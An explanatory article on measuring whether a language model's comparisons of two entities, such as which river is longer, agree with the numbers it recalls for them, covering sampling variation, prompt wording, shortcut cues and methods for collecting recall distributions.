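# Measuring whether a language model's comparisons agree with its recalled facts when the recalled values vary

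## What is measured, and why the recalled value is not one number

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on large amounts of text stores facts in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so many models can state quantities, such as the length of a river or the population of a city, without looking them up. They can also compare two quantities. Anyone who knows the lengths of two rivers knows which is longer, so one would expect a model's comparisons to agree with the values it recalls. Researchers test this by asking the same model both kinds of question and checking whether the answers agree.

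Suppose an experimenter asks a model, "What is the length of the Elbe river in km?", and it answers 1,094 km. Asked the same question about the Vistula in a separate conversation, it answers 1,047 km. In a third conversation, the experimenter asks which of the two rivers is longer, and the model answers "Vistula", although its stated lengths make the Elbe 47 km longer. The conversations are separate so that the model cannot see the stated lengths when it chooses. The wording of the length question comes from *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which found such mismatches to be common.

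### Retrieval or a shortcut

Recall-then-compare is the hypothesis that a model answers a comparison question by retrieving each entity's value internally and comparing the two. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether one footballer is older than another. The model would recall the two birth years, without having to write them down, then compare them and select the answer that fits.

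A model may instead rely on a shortcut, meaning a cue other than the two values. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, give the example of France and Brazil. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France about 552,000, but the training text they counted mentions France about 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million. When the question is which country is larger, "between France and Brazil", a model that picks the more familiar name or the name listed first will choose France, while a model that compares the areas will choose Brazil.

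Accuracy is poor evidence of which of these a model is doing, because shortcuts are often right. Over 215 countries and territories, Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and of mention count, so a model that chose by fame alone would still do better than chance at naming the larger country. Agreement with the model's own stated values is a better test. If the choice comes from comparing those values, it should follow them even where they are wrong, so a model whose stated lengths wrongly make the Vistula the longer river should still choose the Vistula. Agreement doesn't prove that the model compared the values, though, because a model that guesses lengths from fame and also chooses by fame will agree with itself too.

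There is evidence for both routes. Chan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a model's choices from mention counts, order of mention and the true values, then measured how much accuracy the regression lost when they removed each one. They applied it to OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. On country area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters developed a preference for a position in the prompt and kept it, while in the versions with 13 and 32 billion the areas came to matter as training went on. The regression used true areas, so it bears on whether choices track the real sizes of countries rather than the sizes the model would state. El-Shangiti and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activations that tracks birth year. Pushing the second person's representation along it flipped more answers than pushing it in a random direction. For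 latitude the advantage over a random push was much smaller, but the model was already close to guessing. Retrieval seems to happen in some models for some attributes, so the question remains open for any new pairing of model and attribute.

### How a model arrives at a stated number

A model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the form that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out, a token with score *z*ᵢ gets the probability

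*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the choice of a token. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the four get about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the first token to 87 percent and all but wipes out the last, while doubling it brings the first down to 45 percent and lifts the last to 8.

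A separate step, the decoder, then picks one token. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks the second token about one time in five. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. People also call this temperature zero, which software has to treat as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. The new token is added to the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

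A model usually repeats this cycle several times to write a river length. A tokenizer might split "1,094" into "1", a comma and "094". Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe the possibilities as a sampling tree. Each branch carries the probability of the next token given the tokens before it, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole string. If "1" has probability 0.95, the comma then has 1.0 and "094" then has 0.6, the model writes "1,094" with probability 0.57. Other strings, such as "1094 km", express the same length, so the probability of the value is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

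Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it may not produce the most probable number. Suppose the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the model starts its answer with "1" with probability 0.55 and with "9" with probability 0.45. Five equally likely lengths start with "1", so each has probability 0.11. The only length that starts with "9" is 980 km, so it has probability 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "1" first and therefore returns one of the five less probable lengths.

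A recalled value is the number a model outputs when someone asks about one entity alone, for example how long the Elbe is. It is one draw from the model's recall distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the different recalled values for that entity under specified prompts and sampling settings.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. Above temperature zero, the decoder draws afresh each time, so the same prompt can return a different number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this variation, though for stated probabilities rather than recalled facts. When the same prompt was run a second time on a subset of 20 items, the two reported values differed on average by 9.6, 7.7 and 2.3 points in the three model set-ups tested. Because replies can vary, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues,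 2026) samples eight responses to every question at temperature 1 and measures the share that is correct, rather than relying on one reply.

The spread also carries some information. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that answers with good support in the training data cluster, while guesses scatter. It also warns that all the samples come from the same parameters and share any systematic error in them. A thousand samples will therefore measure the recall distribution very well but may not help determine the river's actual length.

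Wording is the second source of variation, and it matters even without sampling. Rephrasing a question changes the model's input, which can change every probability that follows. Lehmann and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and still got different numbers for the same entity from three phrasings of one question, especially in smaller models. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried ten phrasings and found that Llama 3 8B stated between 47.6 and 72.0 percent of latitudes correctly, depending on the phrasing. The range for birth years was narrower, from 66.0 to 72.3 percent.

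A wrong length under one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts that a model has encoded, meaning it can reproduce them when given the passage that originally preceded them, from facts it can recall across differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The recall test was strict, since a model had to get four questions right more often than not, and two of them asked for the fact in reverse. A comparison question is another wording, so it may lead the model to recall a length that none of the direct questions elicits.

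The last source of variation is rounding in the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) identifies it as the reason the same prompt at temperature zero can give different answers on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and in fast graphics-processor routines that order depends on how much other work is in the same batch. Commercial services batch many users' requests together without telling them, as Hydari and Iqbal note, and fixing the random seed does not prevent the resulting variation. The hardware also affects the answers, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) lists it among the factors that users often cannot control.

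In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times on four open models, varying the other prompts in the batch, and recorded the token probabilities. Most probabilities hardly changed, and those that did were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax formula explains why. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is 0.25δ at *p* = 0.5 and only 0.01δ at *p* = 0.99. Rounding will therefore rarely change the greedy answer when the model strongly favours one river, but it can when the two names are almost equally probable.

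Herbold and Lemmerich argue that anyone who reports uncertainty in a model's output should say which parts of the process they held fixed and which they varied. This matters for recalled values because a hundred samples from one prompt and a hundred spread over several wordings can give quite different recall distributions for the same river.

### A spread of answers without a random draw inside

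An experimenter can compare the Elbe and the Vistula by drawing a length for each from the model's recall distribution and naming the river with the larger number. A standard model does not make its own comparisons this way.

The computation that turns a prompt into token scores is a fixed series of multiplications, sums and similar operations. With the same tokens, the same parameters and the same numerical conditions, Hydari and Iqbal explain, it gives the same scores. Some training methods do inject randomness, but models normally run with those switched off. Even designs that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks choose the route by calculation and not by a coin toss. The deliberate random draw comes afterwards, when the decoder picks a token. (Rounding differences between runs come earlier, but nobody put them there as a draw, and they do not amount to picking one length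 out of a range.)

When a comparison prompt asks only for a name, the model computes how likely "Elbe" and "Vistula" are to start the answer before the decoder makes its first draw. Any retrieving and comparing that went into those probabilities happened inside the fixed computation. Chan and colleagues use this to read a model's preference, without sampling, from the scores at the first token where the two names differ.

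The spread of stated lengths is therefore a property of the output, and the lengths need not vary inside the model when it compares the rivers. Suppose two models have identical recall distributions for both rivers. One compares a single length for each river, perhaps the most frequent one, and outputs the Elbe almost every time. The other uses the full range of lengths for each river and gives the Elbe a probability that reflects how far the two ranges overlap. Both models recall and then compare, so we could not tell them apart from their stated lengths. We also cannot infer from an 80 to 20 split in the choices that the model draws lengths at random internally, since a fixed computation can produce a probability of 0.8.

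A random draw does precede the comparison when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the lengths in that reasoning are sampled tokens and the final choice follows from text that contains them. Each wording and each order of the names may also shift the internal values in its own direction. Across hundreds of pairs, these shifts can look just like noise, but unlike a random draw, the shift is the same each time the same prompt is run.

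### Two probabilities

The measurement uses two probabilities for each pair of entities, A and B. The recall-implied probability, *r*, is the probability that a value drawn from A's recall distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. The choice probability, *c*, is the probability that the model names A as the larger when asked to compare the two directly. The independent draws are part of the experimenter's calculation, not a claim about what happens inside the model.

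Suppose the model gives the Elbe's length as 1,094 km with probability 0.7 and 1,000 km with probability 0.3. It gives the Vistula's length as 1,047 km with probability 0.8 and 990 km with probability 0.2. When asked directly which river is longer, it answers the Elbe 95 times out of 100.

- *r* = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, because 1,094 km beats both Vistula values and 1,000 km beats only the lower one.
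- *c* is about 0.95.

The Elbe is longer than the Vistula when the most frequent recalled lengths are compared, and the model picks the Elbe in all but one choice in twenty. But the Vistula is longer in about one pair of sampled lengths in four. An experimenter who collected only one length for each river and one choice could easily get a contradiction, such as 1,094 km for the Elbe, 1,047 km for the Vistula, and "Vistula" as the longer river. When a choice and a recalled order differ, the model may be choosing by some means other than the lengths, or the difference may be due to chance in sampling.

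## How agreement has been measured with one number per entity

An experimenter can avoid dealing with variation in a model's recalled values by keeping one number for each entity, such as a river, and checking the model's choices against those numbers. In a paper published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Lehmann and colleagues did this for ten attributes and ten models. They concluded that models often choose by shortcut even when their own numbers would give the right answer. How strongly the results support that conclusion depends on how they reduced a spread of possible answers to one number per entity.

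### The experiment

For each attribute, Lehmann and colleagues took up to 1,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, favouring those with the most page views. The attributes were river length, mountain elevation, building height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, atomic number, pepper hotness and people's social media followers. To mix close pairs with distant ones, they sorted the entities by true value, split the list in half and gave each entity one random partner from each half.

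The ten models belong to four families that anyone can download: Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion) and Mistral (7 and 24 billion). They include no leading commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

Each pair had twelve comparison prompts, made from six wordings with the names in both orders. Three of the wordings were about which entity was larger and three about which was smaller. Every answer counted separately, so a model that always picked the first name would match its own recalled values in exactly half of its answers.

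To get the recalled values, the experimenters asked the model about each entity alone in three wordings and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. They computed three measures from the greedy answers to both kinds of question.

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct comparisons that are correct.
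- Internal consistency is the share of direct comparisons that match the order implied by one recalled value per entity.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons for which the recalled values put the two entities in the true order.

Suppose a model recalls 1,000 km for the Elbe and 1,047 km for the Vistula, but correctly picks the Elbe as the longer river in nine of its twelve answers. On this pair, its pairwise accuracy is 75 percent, its internal consistency is 25 percent and its numerical accuracy is zero.

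Numerical accuracy, averaged over the attributes, was well above pairwise accuracy. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but their numbers were not always more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than much bigger models but chose worse, so Lehmann and colleagues argue that missing knowledge cannot explain their poor choices.

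### What sways the choices

They tested three shortcuts: order of mention, popularity (measured by page views), and co-occurrence. Co-occurrence means picking the name more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest". They measured this association with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together.

Popularity often favoured the right answer here too. The more popular river was the longer one in 61 percent of pairs, and the more popular country had more people in 68 percent. The more popular chemical element was the heavier one in only 24 percent, because familiar elements tend to be light. To separate the influences, Lehmann and colleagues classified each comparison by whether popularity favoured the correct entity, whether co-occurrence did, whether the correct entity came first, and whether the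 model's recalled values were in the right order. They then sampled equally from all sixteen combinations, so that the four factors were uncorrelated.

On this balanced subset, they calculated a risk ratio for each influence:

RR = (accuracy when the influence favours the correct answer) / (accuracy when it does not)

A ratio of 1 means the influence makes no difference. Order was the strongest shortcut in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B its ratio was almost 2, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct entity was in its preferred position. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own recalled values grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models, which could mean 75 percent accuracy when those values pointed to the correct entity and 50 percent when they pointed to the wrong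 one. That is far from pure recall-then-compare, because a model that always followed its recalled values would never be right when they pointed to the wrong entity, and its ratio would have no upper limit.

Lehmann and colleagues point out that risk ratios should be compared across models with care, because the same gain gives a larger ratio when the starting point is lower. A rise from 40 to 60 percent gives a ratio of 1.5, while a rise from 60 to 80 percent gives 1.33. They also note that noise in the recalled values pushes the risk ratio towards 1. The experimenter sets the order of the names and so knows it exactly, but has only a noisy record of what the model recalls. This biases the comparison between order and recalled values towards order, especially in small models, whose stated numbers vary most between wordings.

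### Choices that match the numbers, the shortcuts or both

Lehmann and colleagues next asked whether shortcuts alone could predict each choice. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, with popularity and co-occurrence as the only inputs. Its constant term could capture a preference for one position. They fitted a separate regression for each model, wording and attribute, and tested it on held-out comparisons. They then sorted each choice into one of four groups.

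| Group | Choice matches recalled values | Choice matches regression | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Yes | No | Numerical reasoning |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Shortcuts only | No | Yes | Shortcut |
| Neither | No | No | Unexplained, or noise |

Few choices matched neither the numbers nor the shortcuts, except in the smallest Llama model. Choices that matched both were almost always correct. Those that matched only the numbers were usually correct too, while those that matched only the shortcuts were often wrong. In Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B, more choices matched only the shortcuts than matched only the numbers, and the reverse was true in the larger models. These matches do not show what produced the choices.

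The table below gives the regression's accuracy for each model and the share of comparisons that Lehmann and colleagues discarded because the model gave no usable number or no usable name.

| Model | Discarded, average (%) | Discarded, worst attribute (%) | Regression accuracy, all attributes (%) | Regression accuracy, rivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 5.8 | 19.3 | 59 | 64 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 62 |
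| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4 | 2.8 | 69 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 15.2 | 67 | 60 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.4 | 2.2 | 70 | 67 |
| Llama3-8B | 11.4 | 47.6 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 5.4 | 66 | 63 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 64 | 64 |
| OLMo2-32B | 2.0 | 18.0 | 65 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2 | 1.6 | 65 | 65 |

The regression's accuracy also puts a rough limit on internal consistency. Choices that match both predictions count towards both measures, so the regression's accuracy is higher than internal consistency exactly when the shortcuts-only group is bigger than the numbers-only group. The shortcuts-only group was bigger for Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B, so their internal consistency must have been below about 59 and 60 percent respectively, where random choices would give 50 percent.

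When a choice matches both predictions, the original prompt alone can't distinguish between them. Lehmann and colleagues therefore reran those prompts with the names swapped, which reverses the effect of order but leaves popularity and co-occurrence unchanged. In small and mid-sized models, many choices changed with the order, as the regression predicted. In larger models, about half of the choices still matched both predictions. In about another 30 percent, the model chose the same entity even though the regression now predicted the other one, which is better evidence that the numbers mattered.

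Lehmann and colleagues also compared the numbers-only group with the shortcuts-only group using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. For the gap between the two recalled values, on a logarithmic scale, *d* rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to about 0.79 at 32 billion. Larger models tended to follow their numbers when the numbers were far apart. In the shortcuts-only group, the recalled values were further from the truth and varied more between wordings, most clearly in the largest models. They interpret this as larger models relying on their numbers when the numbers are reliable, though they call the analysis descriptive, not causal.

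### When the model reasons first

Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, using up to 1,024 tokens, so that they could state both numbers before comparing them. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly the same amount, though the four-group breakdown implies a slightly larger rise in consistency, of about 11 points. Agreement still stayed well short of 100 percent. The influence of all three shortcuts became negligible in the two larger models, but order still strongly influenced the smallest.

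An example from Lehmann and colleagues helps explain why. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 m and that of the Grand Colombier as 1,686 m. When asked which was lower, it wrote in its reasoning that they were about 1,482 m and 1,547 m, and correctly chose Mount Davis. The choice fits the heights in the reasoning but contradicts those from the direct questions, so it lowers internal consistency even though the model may have recalled two values and compared them. Alternatively, it may have chosen before recalling both heights, because it wrote that the Grand Colombier was higher before giving any height for it. The researchers found both patterns in the reasoning they read, along with replies that skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens.

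### How a distribution became one number

Keeping the most confident of three answers probably makes the recalled numbers more accurate, if confident answers are more often right. The comparison score, however, counted all twelve answers, including those to the questions about the smaller entity, on which most models did worse. This difference in scoring may explain some of the gap between numerical and pairwise accuracy. Also, if the perplexity used to measure confidence covers the whole reply, a sentence full of predictable words can rank as more confident than a bare number, regardless of the model's confidence in the number itself.

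Selection can also lower internal consistency, because the values selected for the two entities in a pair may come from different wordings. Suppose one wording gives 1,094 km for the Elbe and 1,047 km for the Vistula, and another gives 985 km and 942 km. The Elbe is longer under both wordings. But if the model is most confident in 985 km for the Elbe and 1,047 km for the Vistula, the Vistula is recorded as longer, and a model that consistently chooses the Elbe as the longer river will look inconsistent.

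The number questions also sometimes asked for a different quantity than the comparisons did. For cities, all three number questions asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparisons asked only which city had the larger population. A model could correctly compare the populations within the city limits and still disagree with its metropolitan figures. This mismatch makes agreement harder to interpret, and an experimenter can avoid it by using the same definition in both prompts.

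Greedy decoding can exaggerate a shortcut on close pairs and hide it on others, because it keeps the model's preferred answer but not the strength of the preference. If a model names the Elbe with probability 0.52 when the river is listed first and 0.48 when it is listed second, the greedy answer changes with the order, even though the probability moved by only four points. If order moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the greedy answer stays the same despite the much larger effect. The length recalled by greedy decoding may also be far from most of the recall distribution, so it can conflict with a choice that involved no shortcut.

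When a reply contained several numbers, such as a year as well as a population, or the same height in two units, Lehmann and colleagues kept the number nearest the true value. The instructions asked for short answers, which should have limited how often this happened, but it is fairly clear that the rule makes the numbers look more accurate without doing the same for the choices. It affects internal consistency less. If a model chooses correctly 65 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to its recalled values, each extra point of numerical accuracy adds only 0.3 points of internal consistency. A test of internal consistency should not need the true answer, so a fixed rule, such as taking the first number followed by the right unit, would be safer.

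The discarded comparisons raise a similar problem. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, the two models that gave good numbers but made poor choices, also had the most comparisons discarded. Nearly all of Llama3-8B's were discarded because a number was missing. If it declined to give numbers mainly for obscure entities, the remaining comparisons were ones it knew better, and its numerical accuracy would look too high next to that of a model that always guessed. Mistral-7B's were discarded mostly because of unusable names, so this objection is weaker for that model.

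### What the spread between wordings already shows

Lehmann and colleagues used only one of the three numbers in the main comparison, but they also measured how far the three differed. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the three answers divided by their mean. It is zero when all three agree, and answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give about 0.4. A missing number counts as zero, so two answers of 1,000 and one refusal give 0.71. A high value can therefore mean either that recall is unstable or that the model sometimes declined to answer.

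They describe a coefficient of variation of 0.05 as a tight cluster. For rivers about 1,070 km long, though, that is a standard deviation of about 53 km. The Elbe and the Vistula differ in length by only 47 km, so this much spread can reverse the order of a pair that close.

The pairs in the shortcuts-only group have smaller gaps and wider spread, so their order is the most likely to change if the experimenter keeps a different answer. Some of these pairs may therefore be in the group more because of which answer was kept than because the model used a shortcut. Recomputing internal consistency with each of the three answers in turn would give a first estimate of how many, though greedy answers leave out the variation from sampling.

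### Ratings that conflict with comparisons

People who use language models to grade text face the same problem. A model acting as judge can score each answer alone, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers directly, and the two methods may disagree. The separate score corresponds to the recalled length. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on about 10,800 pairs of answers. They reported a conflict ratio, the share of pairs for which the scores and the direct comparison give different results. Ties count as results, so there is a conflict if the scores are equal but the judge prefers one answer, or if the scores differ but the judge declares a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the conflict ratio was 23.32 percent.

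Wang and colleagues argue that a single whole-number score throws away information. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Their method asks for a score out of 100, reads off the probability of each possible score and takes the average weighted by those probabilities:

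*S* = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*)

It then rescales the result to the original range. The conflict ratio fell to 14.89 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, from 27.95 to 22.60 percent for GPT-4o, and from 36.65 to 29.15 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

The finer scale and the averaging each lowered the ratio. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging on the five-point scale brought it down to 17.08 percent, and the 100-point scale alone brought it to 17.94 percent. Averaging helped GPT-3.5-Turbo much less, lowering its ratio from 24.35 to 24.03 percent. Part of the improvement may reflect fewer tied scores. Copying the normalisation formula as printed would distort the probabilities, because it applies the exponential function to them instead of to the model's raw scores. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would become about 0.69 and 0.31. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all valid scores avoids this.

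In Llama-3.1-70B, more than a third of the conflicts disappeared when only the scoring changed. A large share of a model's apparent self-contradiction about rivers could likewise come from how the experimenter summarises its separate answers. However, the expected score is still a point estimate, and it suits a bounded scale better than an open-ended quantity such as length. One stray answer of 10,940 km among ten would raise the average answer for the Elbe by almost 1,000 km.

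### Judging one's own output

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used pairs of linked tasks instead of numbers. In each test, a model produces something with a stated property, then judges in a separate prompt whether the result has that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the question it wrote. They ran 3,951 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts.

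Some tests had two possible results and others had more, so the same raw agreement could mean different things. Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected for this with

corrected agreement = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *C* is the observed agreement and *p* is the agreement expected by chance. Zero then means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two options, *p* is 0.5 and raw agreement of 75 percent becomes 0.5. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. Averaged over the models, scores ranged from 0.91 for listing attributes that something lacks to −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for recognising a deliberately incomplete explanation.

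A correction of this kind would make internal consistency easier to interpret, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for rivers. Suppose a model chooses by fame and is right 65 percent of the time, its recalled lengths give the right order 80 percent of the time, and errors in the two are independent. The choices and recalled lengths will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 59 percent of comparisons. The formula with *p* = 0.5 then gives the model a score of 0.18, even though it did not use the lengths to choose.

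High agreement is not evidence of reliability either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-consistency were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified, even after accounting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a given concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes on that concept. They also warn that a tendency to answer "yes" could look like consistency, much as a preference for whichever river is named first can affect a comparison of two rivers.

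They checked how stable their results were by running 200 of the tests five times each with the same prompts and settings. On average, 92.3 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result. With five runs and two possible results, that average means two runs of the same test agreed only about 85 to 88 percent of the time, because either run could be in the minority.

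## Collecting the range of values a model recalls

Collecting a recall distribution for each river, rather than one number, requires many more replies from the model and more decisions beforehand. The experimenter first defines the quantity, then writes several prompts for it, samples each prompt repeatedly, and finally converts the replies into numbers using rules that do not depend on the true value.

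### Writing the prompts

The definition covers the attribute, the unit and, for anything that changes, the date. Lisbon has over half a million people within its city limits and close to three million in its metropolitan area, and both figures change from year to year. River lengths also depend on the definition. The Mississippi is more than 2,000 km longer when measured from the source of the Missouri. The comparison prompt needs the same definition.

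The experimenter then writes several wordings, perhaps ten. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires combined wordings to measure the same thing, so they must share the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. "How long is the Elbe in km?" and "State the length of the Elbe in kilometres" meet that condition. "Roughly how long is the Elbe?" encourages the model to round, and adding an instruction to think step by step changes the amount of reasoning, so each needs a separate run.

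Keeping example numbers out of the prompts is safer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens, from 0 to 30, they would take from a shared pool, and included a pre-filled answer in the prompt. When that answer was 18 and the prompt described it as pre-selected but changeable, Llama 3.3 70B answered 18 with probability 0.99. The probability was 0.00 when the prompt called 18 a default and invited the model to select any number it preferred. Choosing a move in a game is different from recalling a fact, but a format instruction such as "for example, 1,000 km" could similarly pull recalled lengths towards 1,000. The large effect of changing one sentence is also a good reason to use more than one wording.

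### Sampling in separate conversations

Each sample needs a new conversation containing only the prompt. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, compared ways of getting random digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt included the previous digit, successive answers were strongly correlated. When it listed all the earlier digits, the model tended to jump away from the latest one. When the model wrote a whole batch in one reply, the sequence could repeat every ten digits. If a model is asked for a river's length twice in the same conversation, its second answer will probably also depend on the first, if only because the model can copy it.

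Separate conversations make the samples independent for a given prompt. The choice of temperature still needs justification because it directly affects the spread of recalled values.

### Turning replies into numbers

Herbold and Lemmerich count the interpretation of a reply as a separate source of uncertainty. A language model can extract different numbers from the same reply on different runs, whereas ordinary code gives the same result every time. The experimenter should set the rules for extracting numbers before seeing any replies and apply the same rules to every entity. For the Elbe, the rules might work as follows.

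| Reply | Recorded value (km) | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "1,094 km" | 1,094 | Number |
| "1,094 km, of which 727 km are in Germany" | 1,094 | Number, first of several |
| "About 680 miles" | 1,094 | Number, converted |
| "Between 1,000 and 1,100 km" | 1,000 and 1,100, as two ends | Range |
| "1.094 km" | None | Unit or format error |
| "I don't have a reliable figure" | None | Refusal |

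The fifth reply is probably 1,094 written with a continental thousands separator. A rule may convert it, but only if the rule is set in advance and applied to every river. Converting it because 1,094 is correct would let the true value influence the parsing. Similarly, replacing a range with its midpoint would record 1,050 km, a length the model never gave.

Refusals can make a model's recall look stable if the spread is recorded as zero when there are fewer than two valid replies. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question with ten random seeds and marks the spread as undefined in such cases. The refusal rate should be reported with the recall distribution, which describes only the replies that contained a number. Instructing the model to reply only with a number will reduce refusals, though some of the numbers may be guesses.

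Researchers also have to decide how strictly to exclude facts with incomplete data. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, graders could label a reply as partly correct or impossible to grade, and such replies did not count towards a question's score. Some questions had no score because all eight replies were of this kind. A strict rule, which dropped a fact if any question needed to classify it had no score, removed 45.8 percent of facts for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, and 5.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A looser rule, which kept a fact if at least one question of each type had a score, removed 10.0 and 1.3 percent. The main conclusions hardly changed, but under the strict rule the two models would have been tested on quite different sets of facts.

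### Reading the distribution from token probabilities

Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because most commercial services do not provide token probabilities. When a service does provide them, the experimenter can instead multiply the probabilities along each path of the sampling tree, as Montero-Porras and colleagues do for two-digit numbers.

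Suppose we prompt a model for the atomic number of tellurium, which is 52, and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. The first token is "5" with probability 0.88, "4" with probability 0.08, "The" with probability 0.02 and "6" with probability 0.01. After "5", the next token is "2" with probability 0.80, "1" with probability 0.12, "3" with probability 0.05 and "4" with probability 0.01, and the reply ends there with probability 0.02.

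- 52 has probability 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704.
- 51 has probability 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106.
- 53 has probability 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.044.
- 54 has probability 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- 5 has probability 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.018.

The single-digit answer 5 gets only the probability that the reply ends after that digit. Without this rule, it would get the full 0.88, which includes the probability of 52. Longer numbers need the same check after their last digit, or the probability for 109 will include that of 1094.

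The probabilities of the five values add up to 0.88, so 0.12 is unaccounted for. Most of it belongs to numbers that begin with "4". The service returned second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote, so the experimenter has to make another call that forces the reply to begin with "4". Not every provider allows this, and Montero-Porras and colleagues left out one model for that reason. Here the extra call could add as much as 0.08, which would bring the total to about 0.96.

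This total is the coverage, the share of probability that the listed valid answers account for. It matters because services often return only the few most probable tokens at each position, five in this case. Montero-Porras and colleagues exclude model and prompt combinations with coverage below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution, and never fill in the missing part. Gu and Shen (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, instead gave tokens outside the top five a probability of zero, after finding that the top five nearly always summed to almost 1. That is reasonable when the total is close to 1, but it would be a mistake in the tellurium example before the second call.

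Excluding rivers with low coverage can bias a study of variation in recall. Montero-Porras and colleagues note that models that spread their probability over many values are likely to fall below the threshold. The excluded rivers would therefore tend to be those with the widest recall distributions, and results from the remaining rivers could overstate the model's internal consistency. Repeated sampling can keep those excluded rivers in the study.

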